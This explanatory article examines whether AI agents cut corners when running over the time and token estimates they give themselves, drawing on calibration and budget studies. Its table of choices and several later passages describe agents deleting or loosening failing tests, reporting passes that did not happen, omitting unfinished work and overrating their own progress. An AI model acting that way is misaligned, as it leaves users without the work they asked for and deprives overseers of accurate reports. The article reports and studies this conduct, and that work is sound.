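# Do AI agents cut corners to meet time and cost estimates they issued themselves?

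## Estimates, targets and limits in an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a browser. People use agents to repair software, search the web, edit documents and run experiments, and often want to know beforehand how long a job will take or what it will cost. An estimate is a prediction of the time, money, steps or tokens a task will take. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes and that its provider bills for. An estimate is self-issued when the agent that gives it also does the work, as is usually the case. The worry is that giving an estimate will change how the agent does the work. An agent running late by its own estimate might drop part of the job, tamper with the tests or report a success that did not happen.

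In a hypothetical case, a user wants an agent to move a web service from an old version of a library to the new one and get the test suite passing again. Such migrations are ordinary agent work, and OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to long runs of its coding agent, lists them among the suitable jobs. The user asks how long it will take, the agent answers 60 minutes, and the user tells it to go ahead. At minute 50, a third of the tests still fail.

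### From request to report

The model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, handles the rest, including giving the model tools, instructions and memory and controlling when a run ends. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes an agent as a system that repeatedly calls the model inside an environment. As Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the harness combines its instructions, a list of tools and the user's message into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a request to run a tool or a final message. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again, sometimes hundreds of times for one user request.

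Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a small job in which a model fixes the failing tests in one file. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the code and the test file, edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its next message contains no tool request, so the run ends.

That last message is both the report to the user and the signal for the harness to stop. The basic loop doesn't compare the message with the state of the files. OpenAI's Goals feature adds a check by instructing the agent to compare the objective with tests, logs and other evidence before marking it complete.

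A user may ask an agent for an estimate, or the agent may volunteer one in its plan. A program that divides work among several agents may also need estimates, since, as *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out, reliable scheduling depends on a system knowing roughly how long its own steps will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark of how agents handle time, began with a study in which the agent had to give a number of minutes in its first line of output and then go straight on to the work. Some harness makers prefer that agents give no estimates. *Claude Code System Prompt*, a developer's capture of the instructions behind Anthropic's coding agent, includes a rule to plan in concrete steps without time estimates.

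### What "60 minutes" can mean

When an agent says a task will take 60 minutes, it could mean any of four things that ordinary speech doesn't distinguish, including a prediction and a promise. A prediction should depend only on the evidence, so if the tests are going badly at minute 50, the agent should make a new one. If the agent made a promise, the user may have scheduled a release for the end of the hour. Bad news about the tests doesn't cancel that promise, but it does give the agent a reason to warn the user. *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, by McConnell, calls this a commitment, which fixes what the software will do, how good it will be and when it will arrive. An agent that delivers at minute 60 with a third of the tests failing has met its commitment on time but not on function or quality.

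The 60 may also be a target, a number the worker is expected to meet and may be judged by. Or it may be a cap, a limit enforced from outside that stops the run when it is reached.

Anthropic offers developers both targets and limits. Its *Task budgets* describes a token allowance for a whole job, with a running countdown that the model can see, and calls it a "soft hint, not a hard cap". This is a target, because the model may exceed it if it is in the middle of something. Anthropic's kit for building agents also lets a developer set a maximum number of tool-using round trips or a maximum spend in dollars. When the run reaches either limit, the harness ends it and returns a result with an error label. In the test-fixing example, a cap of two round trips would have stopped the run before the edit. The label shows the user that the limit ended the run, but no such label appears when an agent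 quietly trims its work to meet a target.

People confuse estimates with targets and commitments. McConnell observes that executives who ask for an estimate often want a commitment, or a plan to meet a target. He told SE Radio, a software engineering podcast, that distinguishing the terms helps engineers avoid making a commitment when they think they are only estimating. A related confusion followed a survey of software providers by Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold, which measured how far projects overran their "most likely" effort. A newspaper article left out that qualification, and the public debate that followed treated the figure as a budget overrun. Budgets typically include a buffer for risk, so the budget overruns were probably much smaller.

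The agent's estimate of 60 has the same gap. If it is a median, half of all such jobs will take longer, even if the forecast is perfect. If it is the most likely duration, more than half usually will, because durations usually have a long tail on the slow side. Under a lognormal distribution, a common model for such data, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, 69 percent of jobs take longer than the most likely time. An overrun is therefore not in itself a sign of a bad estimate or bad work, and it looks like a failure only once somebody has made the 60 a target.

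### How a prediction can become a target

Even if the agent meant its 60 minutes purely as a forecast, the estimate stays in the conversation after the user has read it. The harness sends the earlier conversation with each call to the model, and Bolin notes that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. At minute 50, the model is thus working from a text that includes the user's request, the accumulated tool output and its own statement that the job takes 60 minutes. It can use timestamps in the logs to work out roughly how much time has passed. Unless the agent has revised the forecast, nothing in the text marks it as out of date.

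A user's reply can also make the agent's estimate look like an instruction. Codex gives each item in the prompt a role, and the roles carry decreasing weight in the order system, developer, user, assistant. The agent's own estimate is in an assistant message, which carries the least weight. If the user replies "fine, 60 minutes, go ahead", the same number is now in a user message, where it is hard to tell from an instruction. In long runs, the estimate may also lose its conditions. When a conversation approaches the limit of the context window, the most tokens a model can handle in one call, Codex replaces it with a summary. That summary could easily keep "60 minutes" and omit "if the tests are in good shape".

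This evidence shows only that the number is available to the model, and models differ a good deal in how closely they follow a number. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for the full length of a period set by the user. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63 percent of its runs within 5 percent of the requested time, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ended 4 percent. For estimates the agent issues itself, they raised the possibility that asking for a forecast in the same turn as the work changes how long the agent works. They separated the two in later studies but did not measure the effect. A test of it would hold the task fixed and vary only what the agent had said beforehand.

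### The choices at minute 50

With ten minutes left on its own estimate, the agent can do any of the following.

| What the agent does | What the user learns | Cutting corners? |
|---|---|---|
| Works past 60 minutes and says so | The estimate was too low | No |
| Stops and asks for more time | The estimate was too low, and the decision is theirs | No |
| Delivers the working part and names the failing tests | Exactly what is missing | No |
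| Delivers the working part and leaves the rest unmentioned | Nothing about the gap | Yes |
| Deletes or loosens the failing tests | The suite passes | Yes |
| Leaves the tests failing and reports that they pass | Something false | Yes |

The third row is harder to classify. A shortcut means leaving out or weakening part of the requested work in order to finish, so an open cut in scope is also a shortcut. It isn't corner-cutting, because the user can see the gap and send the agent back. But the estimate may still have caused it. If the same agent would have carried on to minute 75 and finished had it stated no estimate, then the 60-minute estimate is the reason the user got only part of the migration, even if the agent reported the gap candidly.

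Changing the tests takes some judgment because a migration makes some of them obsolete. For example, a test that looks for the old library's exact error message should change. But if the new version of a test would no longer catch a broken service, the change is reward hacking, which means satisfying the test or score without accomplishing the intended task. An agent that disables a dozen failing tests and lists them in its report has openly reduced the scope of its work.

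The last row is overclaiming, which means reporting work that the agent did not do, according to the record of the run. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, use nearly the same definition, which doesn't require judging whether the agent meant to deceive. They gave agents sets of files to review and sorted the reports on incomplete reviews into admissions, omissions and explicit overclaims, which correspond to the third, fourth and sixth rows above. Agents can also overclaim on jobs that succeed, since the report on a successful task can still misdescribe what the agent observed or what its files contain (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, 2026). For example, the migration might pass every test at minute 58, but the agent might report a speed check it never ran.

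Agents' admissions of partial completion or failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build other agents, then compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of the runs. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

### What has to hold for the worry to be right

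The estimate pushes the agent into one of the last three rows only if four links hold together.

1. **The estimate is too low.** If the migration takes 40 minutes there is nothing to cut. Most of the forecasts that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collected were too high, so this link will often be missing.
2. **The agent can tell.** A language model has no internal clock and has to infer the time from cues in its context. It also has to judge how much work remains, and a third of the tests may be failing because of one bad import or because of twenty separate faults. A false belief would do just as well here: an agent at minute 20 that takes it to be minute 55 is under the same pressure, even if its estimate was perfectly good.
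3. **It treats the number as binding.** An agent that reads its 60 as a forecast will simply revise it.
4. **A shortcut looks cheaper than an admission.** Effort alone cannot explain this one. "A third of the tests still fail" takes a single message, and so does "all tests pass". The difference has to come from how the agent expects the message to be received, or from habits it acquired in training. Smyth and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts, can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty.

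The full chain occurs only when every link holds, so a real effect could be rare and hard to find. If, for illustration, each link held in half of the cases where the earlier ones held, the full chain would occur in one job out of sixteen.

Corner-cutting can also happen without an estimate. Smyth and colleagues put no pressure on their agents to conceal anything, and many still presented incomplete reviews as complete. So a false report at minute 60 is weak evidence that the 60-minute estimate caused it. In a small informal experiment, *Claude Code in a Crunch* (2026), the blogger subaud told some agents that a customer demo was due the next morning and asked every agent for a time estimate. One agent under the deadline reported that it had implemented all six requirements of a table parser, but a reviewer found one missing. The agents had estimated 25 to 35 minutes for that task, and the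 run took 12, so the agent had not run out of the time it had estimated.

### When the estimate is too generous

Suppose the migration needs only 15 minutes and the agent has estimated 60. If the agent treats its estimate as a target rather than a prediction, it may fill the other 45 minutes instead of finishing early. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko saw similar behavior when the user had set the period. Among 158 Astra runs whose transcripts they could classify, 14 explicitly went to sleep after appearing to finish, and 74 re-checked earlier work. Re-checking can be useful, and the sleeping was partly obedience, since the user had asked for the full period. An agent that slept for 45 minutes because of its own estimate would not be following a user's instruction.

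An inflated estimate can also end the work too soon. At minute 50 the agent may judge that the failing tests need another two hours, when the fix is one line of configuration, and hand over a partial result. Anthropic warns developers that a model whose token budget is clearly too small may decline the job, cut its scope drastically or stop early. An agent that overestimates the remaining work can mistake an adequate budget for one that is too small. As subaud observes, an agent that expects a 90-second task to take half an hour also cannot tell whether a deadline is tight or easy to meet.

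## How well agents predict their own time and cost

An estimate can push an agent to cut corners only if the estimate is too low or the agent believes it is. Studies have found that agents mostly overestimate how many minutes a task will take them, and separate studies have found that they mostly underestimate how many tokens they will use.

These studies measure calibration, which is how closely predictions match what happens over many cases. A badly calibrated forecaster may predict too high or too low on average, or give nearly the same estimate for short and long jobs. A forecaster can also be right on average and still be far too high on some jobs and far too low on others.

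### A standing guess of an hour and a half

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran their first timing studies on ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks. In each task, the agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must recreate the program from scratch, without internet access. Current agents can't complete many of these tasks, so they have to decide for themselves when to stop. Each agent gave its estimate at the start of the run and could see it while working.

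Anthropic's Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes and took 17.5. Both models predicted roughly an hour and a half for almost every task, and Opus's average prediction was closer because its runs happened to take about that long on average. On the runs that Opus finished in under 25 minutes, it overestimated by about as much as GPT-5.5 did.

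The researchers capture this with a statistic they call the compression exponent. They fit a straight line to the logarithms of the forecasts and the runtimes:

log(forecast) = α + β × log(runtime)

The slope β is the exponent. If it is 1, forecasts grow in proportion to runtimes, and if it is 0, every task gets the same forecast. The exponent was 0.24 for Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for GPT-5.5, so the forecasts of both were close to a fixed guess. At 0.24, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast only about 1.7 times as long (10^0.24 ≈ 1.7).

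A fixed estimate is too high for easy tasks and too low for hard ones, so the agent overruns its estimate on the tasks it struggles with. Opus's runs lasted between 10 and 177 minutes. If its estimate for the longest run was near its average estimate, that run went more than an hour over.

The estimate may have changed how long the agent worked, so the runtime is not an independent check on the estimate's accuracy. GPT-5.5 stopped after about a quarter of the time it had predicted, which is evidence against a strong effect. Opus's close match is harder to interpret, because it could reflect either an accurate prediction or the estimate's influence on how long Opus worked.

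In their later studies, the researchers therefore had one session forecast the time and cost and a fresh session do the task without seeing the forecast. This measures forecasting more cleanly, but the agent doing the work no longer has an estimate to meet. The later results can therefore show how wrong such estimates tend to be, but not how agents respond to them.

When the two steps were separated, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still overestimated how long the ProgramBench tasks would take. Sol tended to stop after about half an hour, almost regardless of the task. In different versions of the forecasting session, the agent could read only the task text, read the text and the documentation, or try the program in a sandbox. Access to the documentation or sandbox didn't make the forecasts more accurate, and it led Sol to predict longer times.

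### Forecasts across 222 tasks

ProgramBench contains one kind of work, but in August 2026 the researchers reported forecasts for a much more varied suite. Among runs that scored at least 95 percent, Fable 5 overestimated its time by a factor of 3.1 and Sol by a factor of 9.9. The fuller AgentTime study from October covers 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including multiple-choice science questions, software repair, office work on a computer and training small models. The researchers removed the benchmarks' own time limits, ran each agent in its maker's harness and kept the timer outside the agent's container. They compared each forecast with a run that had no requested duration.

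| Agent | Forecasts too high | Median forecast | Median runtime | Average overestimate | Typical miss | Compression exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3× | 2.6× | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4× | 2.9× | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3× | 3.8× | 0.89 |

In the "average overestimate" column, forecasts that are too high and too low offset each other, while the "typical miss" column ignores direction. Astra overestimates by only 1.4 times on average but typically misses by a factor of 2.9, because it makes large errors in both directions. About a third of the forecasts from Astra and Fable 5.1, and about a sixth of those from Sol, were not too high. An agent can therefore exceed its own estimates fairly often even if they are too high on average.

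The exponents are now close to 1, so the nearly fixed guess seen on ProgramBench did not recur. Newer models, forecasts made in separate sessions and far more varied tasks could each explain the change. The variety probably explains much of it. An agent needs little knowledge of its own speed to see that training a model takes longer than answering a multiple-choice question, but telling which of two programs will take longer to rebuild is harder. Chance also flattens the fitted line more when the tasks are alike, because each task was timed only once and, if the true durations are close together, much of the difference between two runtimes is luck that no forecast could predict. Exponents computed within each family of tasks would help to separate these explanations. Until somebody reports them, a user with a list of similar jobs shouldn't assume that the agent can tell the long ones from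 the short ones.

Sol's overestimate likewise fell from 9.9-fold to about threefold between the two reports. The August figure excludes failed runs and comes from a different list of tasks, so the drop is not evidence that the model improved.

The forecasts are high partly because models learned durations from text about human work, which is the usual explanation, but agents do make some allowance for their own speed. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long the same work would take them and how long it would take a skilled human professional. Fable 5's estimates for the human were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. The allowance grew with the size of the job. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable 5 predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human.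 On short tasks, neither agent expected to be faster than a person, which is consistent with the overestimates being worst there.

The newest models in the study are GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1; it doesn't include Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6.2 models. It used maximum reasoning effort throughout, and runtimes also depend on how fast the provider's servers are that day. Astra's average overestimate is less than half that of Sol, which comes from the same company. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if the average overestimate keeps shrinking while the errors vary as widely as they do now, agents will overrun their own estimates more often.

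### Tasks that take seconds

The overestimates are larger on short tasks. In the main experiment of *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, four models estimated how long they would take on each of 68 small tasks, such as writing a function or summarizing a paragraph, and then did them. Most tasks took 1 to 90 seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The correlation between estimated and actual time, which is 0 for unrelated numbers and 1 for a perfect linear relationship, was 0.55 for GPT-5 and 0.35 for GPT-4o. The other two models, both small and open, showed no significant correlation, and their median estimates were too low.

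GPT-5's time estimates became more accurate at higher reasoning effort, with the median overestimate falling from 7.8 times at the minimal setting to 3.8 times at the high one. Its forecasting hardly improved, but the model took longer to do the work, which brought the actual time closer to estimates that were on a human scale. Conversely, if a provider doubles a model's speed, the same estimates become twice as large relative to the actual time, and the prompt contains no information about the change.

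The paper also tests whether models can tell which of two tasks will take longer. On random pairs they were nearly always right. On 26 pairs chosen to be difficult they did about as well as chance, and on the 11 of these where the harder-looking task finishes first, GPT-5 was right only twice. The paper concludes that models judge duration by apparent difficulty. That is plausible, but 11 pairs is a small sample, GPT-4o got six of them right, and in some pairs the two times differ by a fraction of a second. The success on random pairs also matters, since scheduling often requires only a rough ranking.

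After GPT-5 was given feedback on how far it had overestimated one task, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times on the earlier five tasks to 2.3 times on five new ones. The improvement may be partly due to the choice of tasks, and individual estimates were still off by a factor of two to four.

The most informative results for this question come from a separate experiment with six multi-step tasks that required tools. GPT-5 completed each task in 41 to 75 seconds, having overestimated every time by a factor of at least 5.9. GPT-4o completed two quickly and failed the other four, each of which ran for a little over ten minutes. It had underestimated three of those four. Four runs by an old model prove little, but they show how a model that overestimates the time for ordinary tasks can underestimate it when a task goes wrong, which is also when an agent has a reason to take a shortcut.

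### What the clock adds

To judge whether it is late, an agent must know how long it has been working. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko took finished runs of 23 tasks and asked each agent how long its own run had taken, under five conditions that gave it progressively less information. In the first, the agent could call a tool that returned the elapsed time, and its answers were almost exact. In the next three, it had the session with its usual tools, the session without tools, or a replayed transcript, and its answers changed little.

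The estimates became much less accurate when the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the transcript. Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and those of Fable 5.1 and Astra reached about 2.6. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies, so the researchers asked again for a best estimate. Ten closed-book science questions in the sample account for most of Sol's and Astra's error. Without them, the typical error was a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

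Agents thus work out how much time has passed from times recorded during the run, and ordinary agent work records many of them. Test runners print how long they took, file listings include dates, and many of the agents searched their own transcripts for such readings. An agent on a coding job can usually tell that it is past minute 60 if it looks. But the experiment tested agents only on finished runs, and an agent in the middle of a run may not stop to check.

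Agents may also base their time estimates on those of other agents. The same researchers looked at logs from AI Village, a project in which several agents work side by side. After an agent had seen another's estimate, its own next estimate was within two minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one exchange, an agent said it had worked for more than 80 minutes when it had worked for 74. A second agent agreed within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated the claim.

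### How agents rate what they have done

Partway through a job, an agent needs to know how much of the work is done as well as how much time has passed. The ProgramBench results on judging progress are less encouraging. At the end of each run, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to score their own work from 0 to 100 without access to the hidden tests. Both overrated themselves by about 20 percent on average. Their scores had little relation to how well they had done on a given task, and they rated even failed runs highly.

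When the researchers moved this question to a separate turn after the work, Sol still overrated itself, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to programs that passed fewer than half of the tests. Opus 5 usually rated itself more than 10 percent too low, and gave 86 to two runs that had scored 99.5 and 96.7. The later question may have prompted some doubt by suggesting that something was wrong. The model also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so it's unclear from these results whether the model or the timing of the question mattered. On the task of rebuilding PHP, a large programming language, Sol and Opus 5 each guessed a score of around 70 percent but scored 7 and 14.5 percent, respectively.

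An agent that estimates it is 95 percent done when it is far behind has no reason to hurry, and it will report success without trying to hide anything. A false report after an overrun may therefore come from the agent's poor estimate of its progress, not from its time estimate.

### Tokens

Token estimates tend to be wrong in the other direction. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests. Each model worked on every issue four times. In separate sessions, the same agent could explore the code and run the existing tests, but had to finish with a token estimate instead of a fix. The prompt guided it through the stages of the job and included a worked example. Here too, the agent never saw the estimate when it worked on the issue.

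All eight models underestimated how many tokens they would use. The best correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39, for the output tokens (the text the model writes) of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Predictions of input tokens (the text the model reads) were worse for nearly every model, and they stayed low even when the actual counts reached the millions. The worked example, which ended in a total of about 1.3 million tokens, could have pulled the estimates toward that figure, so Bai and colleagues removed it for the two models that could still follow the instructions without it. Their underestimates grew more severe, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

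Input tokens are hard to predict because each call includes the earlier input again. A file that the agent reads at step 3, for example, is billed as input at every later step. Suppose a run begins with 10,000 tokens of input and each call adds 2,000. Twenty calls then use 580,000 input tokens, and forty use 1.96 million. An agent that expected twenty calls and needs forty will take about twice as long as it predicted but use more than three times the input tokens. Providers bill repeated input at a steep discount, but it was still the largest cost in every phase of the work when Bai and colleagues broke down the bill for Sonnet 4.5. An agent that overlooks repeated input will therefore underestimate its cost as well.

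*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case. An agent had to answer a question about a very long document. It found the answer in one call, using about 131,000 tokens, but failed to save it because a file with that name already existed. Fixing this took five more calls, each with the document in its context, which brought the total to 787,000 tokens. Nobody would have included those extra calls in an estimate, and they would have added very little time.

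Some of the error is unavoidable because an agent's token use varies between runs on the same issue. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs used about twice the tokens of the cheapest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. A sensible forecast would therefore be a range. Ouyang and colleagues asked agents for ranges, using newer models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The 90 percent ranges that agents gave before starting a task contained the actual total only 52.7 percent of the time, so they were far too narrow.

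Their single best guesses were more accurate. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 missed by 152,000 tokens on average, about 32 percent of a typical run. Always guessing the median of past runs, without looking at the task, gave an average miss of 179,000, so inspecting the code reduced the error by about 15 percent. These averages don't show whether the guesses were too high or too low, so they neither confirm nor contradict the low bias that Bai and colleagues found in older models. In the BAGEN benchmark, agents partway through a task underestimated the budget they still needed, which adds some support for that bias.

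Predicting also uses tokens. In Bai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's estimate cost less than 6 percent as much as the task itself and Sonnet 4.5's about a third as much, while estimates from Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task. The extra spending did not produce better forecasts. Updating the estimate during a run uses more tokens than making it once. Ouyang and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a series of token budgets and had the agent make new forecasts as each run went on. The forecasts used an average of 166,000 tokens per run, compared with 134,000 for the work itself.

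Their own system, TokenCast, avoids this by forecasting without the agent. It uses small statistical models trained on records of earlier runs, and its forecasts take about 0.033 seconds per run in total. Before a run starts, it is no better than the agents overall. For Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, its forecasts were off by 151,000 tokens on average, and the agent's own by 139,000. Once a run is under way, it does much better because it uses data from each completed call. With GPT-5.4, its average error in predicting the remaining tokens was 80,000, compared with 126,000 for the agent.

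### Slack in minutes, pressure in tokens

The same job can thus be well under its estimate in one unit and well over it in the other. Suppose the agent doing the library migration estimates 60 minutes and 500,000 tokens, but the work needs 30 minutes and a million tokens. Halfway through the work, at minute 15, the agent has used a quarter of its estimated time and all of its estimated tokens. It has room to check its work if it treats the time estimate as a target, but if it treats the token estimate as one, it has to stop, ask for more tokens or leave something out.

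No study has yet collected both time and cost predictions from the same agent on the same tasks. The token results that show the direction of the error come from models up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, while the largest timing study used later models. Some of the contrast could therefore reflect differences in model generation or task type. There is still good reason to expect the contrast to persist, because the cost of resending the conversation grows faster than the number of steps, and the time mostly doesn't.

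Slack also helps less than it might, because agents often leave it unused. A generous time estimate removes one reason to hurry but doesn't give the agent a reason to be thorough. In *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026), 65.6 percent of runs on a benchmark called AutoLab ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32 percent of the budget. The benchmark had set that budget, so the agents weren't ignoring their own estimates. They tended to stop soon after submitting work, whether or not there was time to improve it.

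A low token estimate puts pressure on an agent only if the agent can see how many tokens it has used. Timestamps often appear in ordinary tool output, but a running token count appears only if the harness supplies one, as Anthropic's task budgets do. Without a count, an agent may exceed its own estimate without noticing. The estimate can still do harm if the user adopts it as a cap, because the harness then stops the run at a number that was probably too low, before the agent can choose what to leave out or say what is missing.

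## Whether agents hold themselves to numbers they have stated

A wrong estimate changes an agent's work only if the agent tries to meet it. Nobody knows how often agents do, because no published experiment has kept the number fixed and varied only who issued it. The main forecasting studies did not show the estimate to the agent doing the work, and in most studies of pressure, the experimenters chose the number.

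Analysts can't answer the question from records of ordinary agent use either, because the hard tasks that cause overruns probably also lead to more dropped requirements and false reports, whether or not anyone asked for an estimate. Late runs would then show more corner-cutting than punctual ones even if the estimates had no influence.

The first ProgramBench study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, in which agents could see their own estimates as they worked, only partly answers the question. GPT-5.5's early stops show that it did not treat its estimate as time it had to fill, but it may still have treated it as an upper limit. Testing this requires an agent that is running late by its own estimate.

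### A model's own budget, returned as an instruction

The nearest published test, *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, December 2024), uses mathematics questions rather than agent work. Its method, TALE-EP, prompts a model twice. The first prompt gives the model a question and asks it to estimate the minimum number of tokens needed for a complete and accurate answer. The second repeats the question and tells the model to think step by step using fewer tokens than that estimate. The paper compares this method with the same model thinking step by step without a token budget.

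| Model and questions | Accuracy, no budget | Accuracy, own budget | Tokens, no budget | Tokens, own budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, average of six sets | 83.8% | 81.0% | 461 | 149 |
| GPT-4o-mini, grade-school problems | 81.4% | 84.5% | 318 | 77 |
| GPT-4o-mini, college mathematics | 78.0% | 70.0% | 676 | 260 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 84.0% | 80.0% | 602 | 182 |
| Yi-lightning, college mathematics | 79.3% | 76.7% | 998 | 374 |
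| o3-mini, college mathematics | 97.3% | 96.7% | 1,164 | 678 |

On average, GPT-4o-mini wrote about a third as many tokens, and its accuracy fell by less than three points. Accuracy fell eight points on college mathematics but rose three on grade-school problems, so the shorter working reduced accuracy mainly on the hard questions.

A lower budget doesn't always produce a shorter answer. In one example, GPT-4o-mini was asked for the total hours of five after-work activities and used 258 tokens with no budget, 86 with a budget of 50, and 157 with a budget of 10. Han and colleagues call this "token elasticity". When they kept halving the budget on college mathematics questions, the token count fell at first and then rose. They attribute this to the model no longer following a limit that is too tight to meet and returning to longer reasoning. If agents behave the same way, an estimate that is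 moderately too low would do more harm than one that is far too low, because the agent would still try to meet it.

TALE-EP shows that a model's own estimate can shorten its later work, but not that the model was trying to keep to what it had said. The estimate comes back as an instruction, and nothing in the answering prompt identifies it as the model's own. The model also estimated a minimum, which is a tight target rather than a forecast of what it would normally use. Without a comparison in which the same number came from someone else, the model may simply have been obeying a length limit. The experiment is therefore a fair model of cases where the user replies "fine, 60 minutes, go ahead", but a poor one of cases where nobody has repeated the agent's estimate.

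### Coding agents that ignored a budget

Agents doing longer work have responded much less to token budgets. The evidence comes from Ramp Labs' 2026 study, *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. The title is misleading for this question because the experimenters, not the agents, set the budgets. Ramp sells spend-control products, so it has a commercial interest in the study's conclusion that spending should be controlled from outside the agent. That interest is no reason to dismiss the measurements, but the write-up gives few details about the interventions that failed.

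The main coding agent was GPT-5.4 in a minimal harness with only a command line. It worked on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues that Bai and colleagues used. Each task began with a budget of 50,000 tokens. The prompt included a live count of tokens used and remaining, with a warning that exceeding the budget would stop the run and fail the task.

In Ramp Labs' tests, no agent mentioned the budget in more than 14,000 messages from several model families. Success rates, average spending and the number of turns also didn't meaningfully change, which is stronger evidence, since an agent can use a number without mentioning it. Ramp Labs then told the agents that their score would fall as they spent more tokens, but this had no visible effect either. The agents had a tool for requesting more budget and didn't use it in over 5,000 turns.

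The size of the budget may explain part of this. Ouyang and colleagues' forecasting errors for GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark imply a typical run of roughly 475,000 tokens, including input that the harness resends with every call. Ramp Labs doesn't say whether its meter counted repeated input. If it did, the agents had about a tenth of the tokens they needed, and Han and colleagues saw models disregard budgets they had no hope of meeting. The agents might have behaved differently with a budget of 300,000 tokens.

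Ramp Labs next made the agent choose between extending its own budget and ending the work when the tokens ran out. The agent extended the budget 97 percent of the time when approval was the default, but 79 percent of the time when the prompt presented the two options side by side in neutral wording. The code had not changed, so at least some of these decisions depended on how the prompt presented the choice. Continuing was also sensible for an agent told to finish the task and with nothing to gain by stopping.

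In the last part of the study, a separate model decided whether to approve more budget. It was given the task and a snapshot of the work, but not the coding agent's opinion of it. Ramp Labs selected 100 tasks on which the agent had hit the budget limit, half of which would succeed with more budget and half of which would fail. The model scored 1 point for approving a run that succeeded, 0 for approving one that failed, and half a point for any denial, so approving gave a better expected score only when success was more likely than not. Always approving, always denying and guessing at random would each be right half the time.

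| Approver | Snapshot only | Given the task's true odds | Given bad advice | Given good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 100% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 100% | 20% | 84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% | 52% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 100% | 34% | 90% |

When given only the snapshot, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 were the only models that clearly did better than chance. Ramp Labs published separate accuracy figures for the half of the tasks that deserved approval and the half that didn't, and these imply that every model approved between 53 and 59 percent of the tasks. That doesn't fit its statement that the other four approved in almost every case. A model that did so would be right on almost all the tasks that deserved approval and wrong on almost all the others.

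Separating the approver from the worker thus removed a conflict of interest but did not produce good judgment. The perfect scores show only that the models could act on the right answer once they had it. The advice came as a brief recommendation from "a colleague", and most approvers followed it even when it was wrong. Other people's opinions can change these models' spending decisions, so it is risky to assume that an agent will treat its own number and a user's number alike.

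### Numbers that agents do respect

Agents obey some limits almost without exception. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested sixteen models as shopping agents for users who had stated a maximum price. When an otherwise suitable item cost 20 percent more than the maximum, the models bought it in 0.4 percent of cases. When the price was below the maximum, agents with fairly broad permission to buy did so 91 to 99 percent of the time, however close the price was to the limit.

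A price ceiling applies to a single action, so the agent can compare two numbers just before it buys. A token budget or time estimate applies to a running total, and no single step obviously breaks it. This difference could explain why the same kind of model keeps to a price ceiling but ignores a limit on a running total, although no study has tested this.

Some models can still use a running total to guide their work. On the same tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for different periods, the longest 16 times the shortest. GPT-6 Astra worked 12.1 times as long on the longest request as on the shortest, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.0 times and Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times. Most of the gap between Astra and Fable remained when the two models swapped harnesses. The user had assigned these periods and told the agents to fill them, so the results are not evidence about how agents treat their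 own forecasts. They show that a result from one model family may not hold in another.

### Promises, plans and earlier answers

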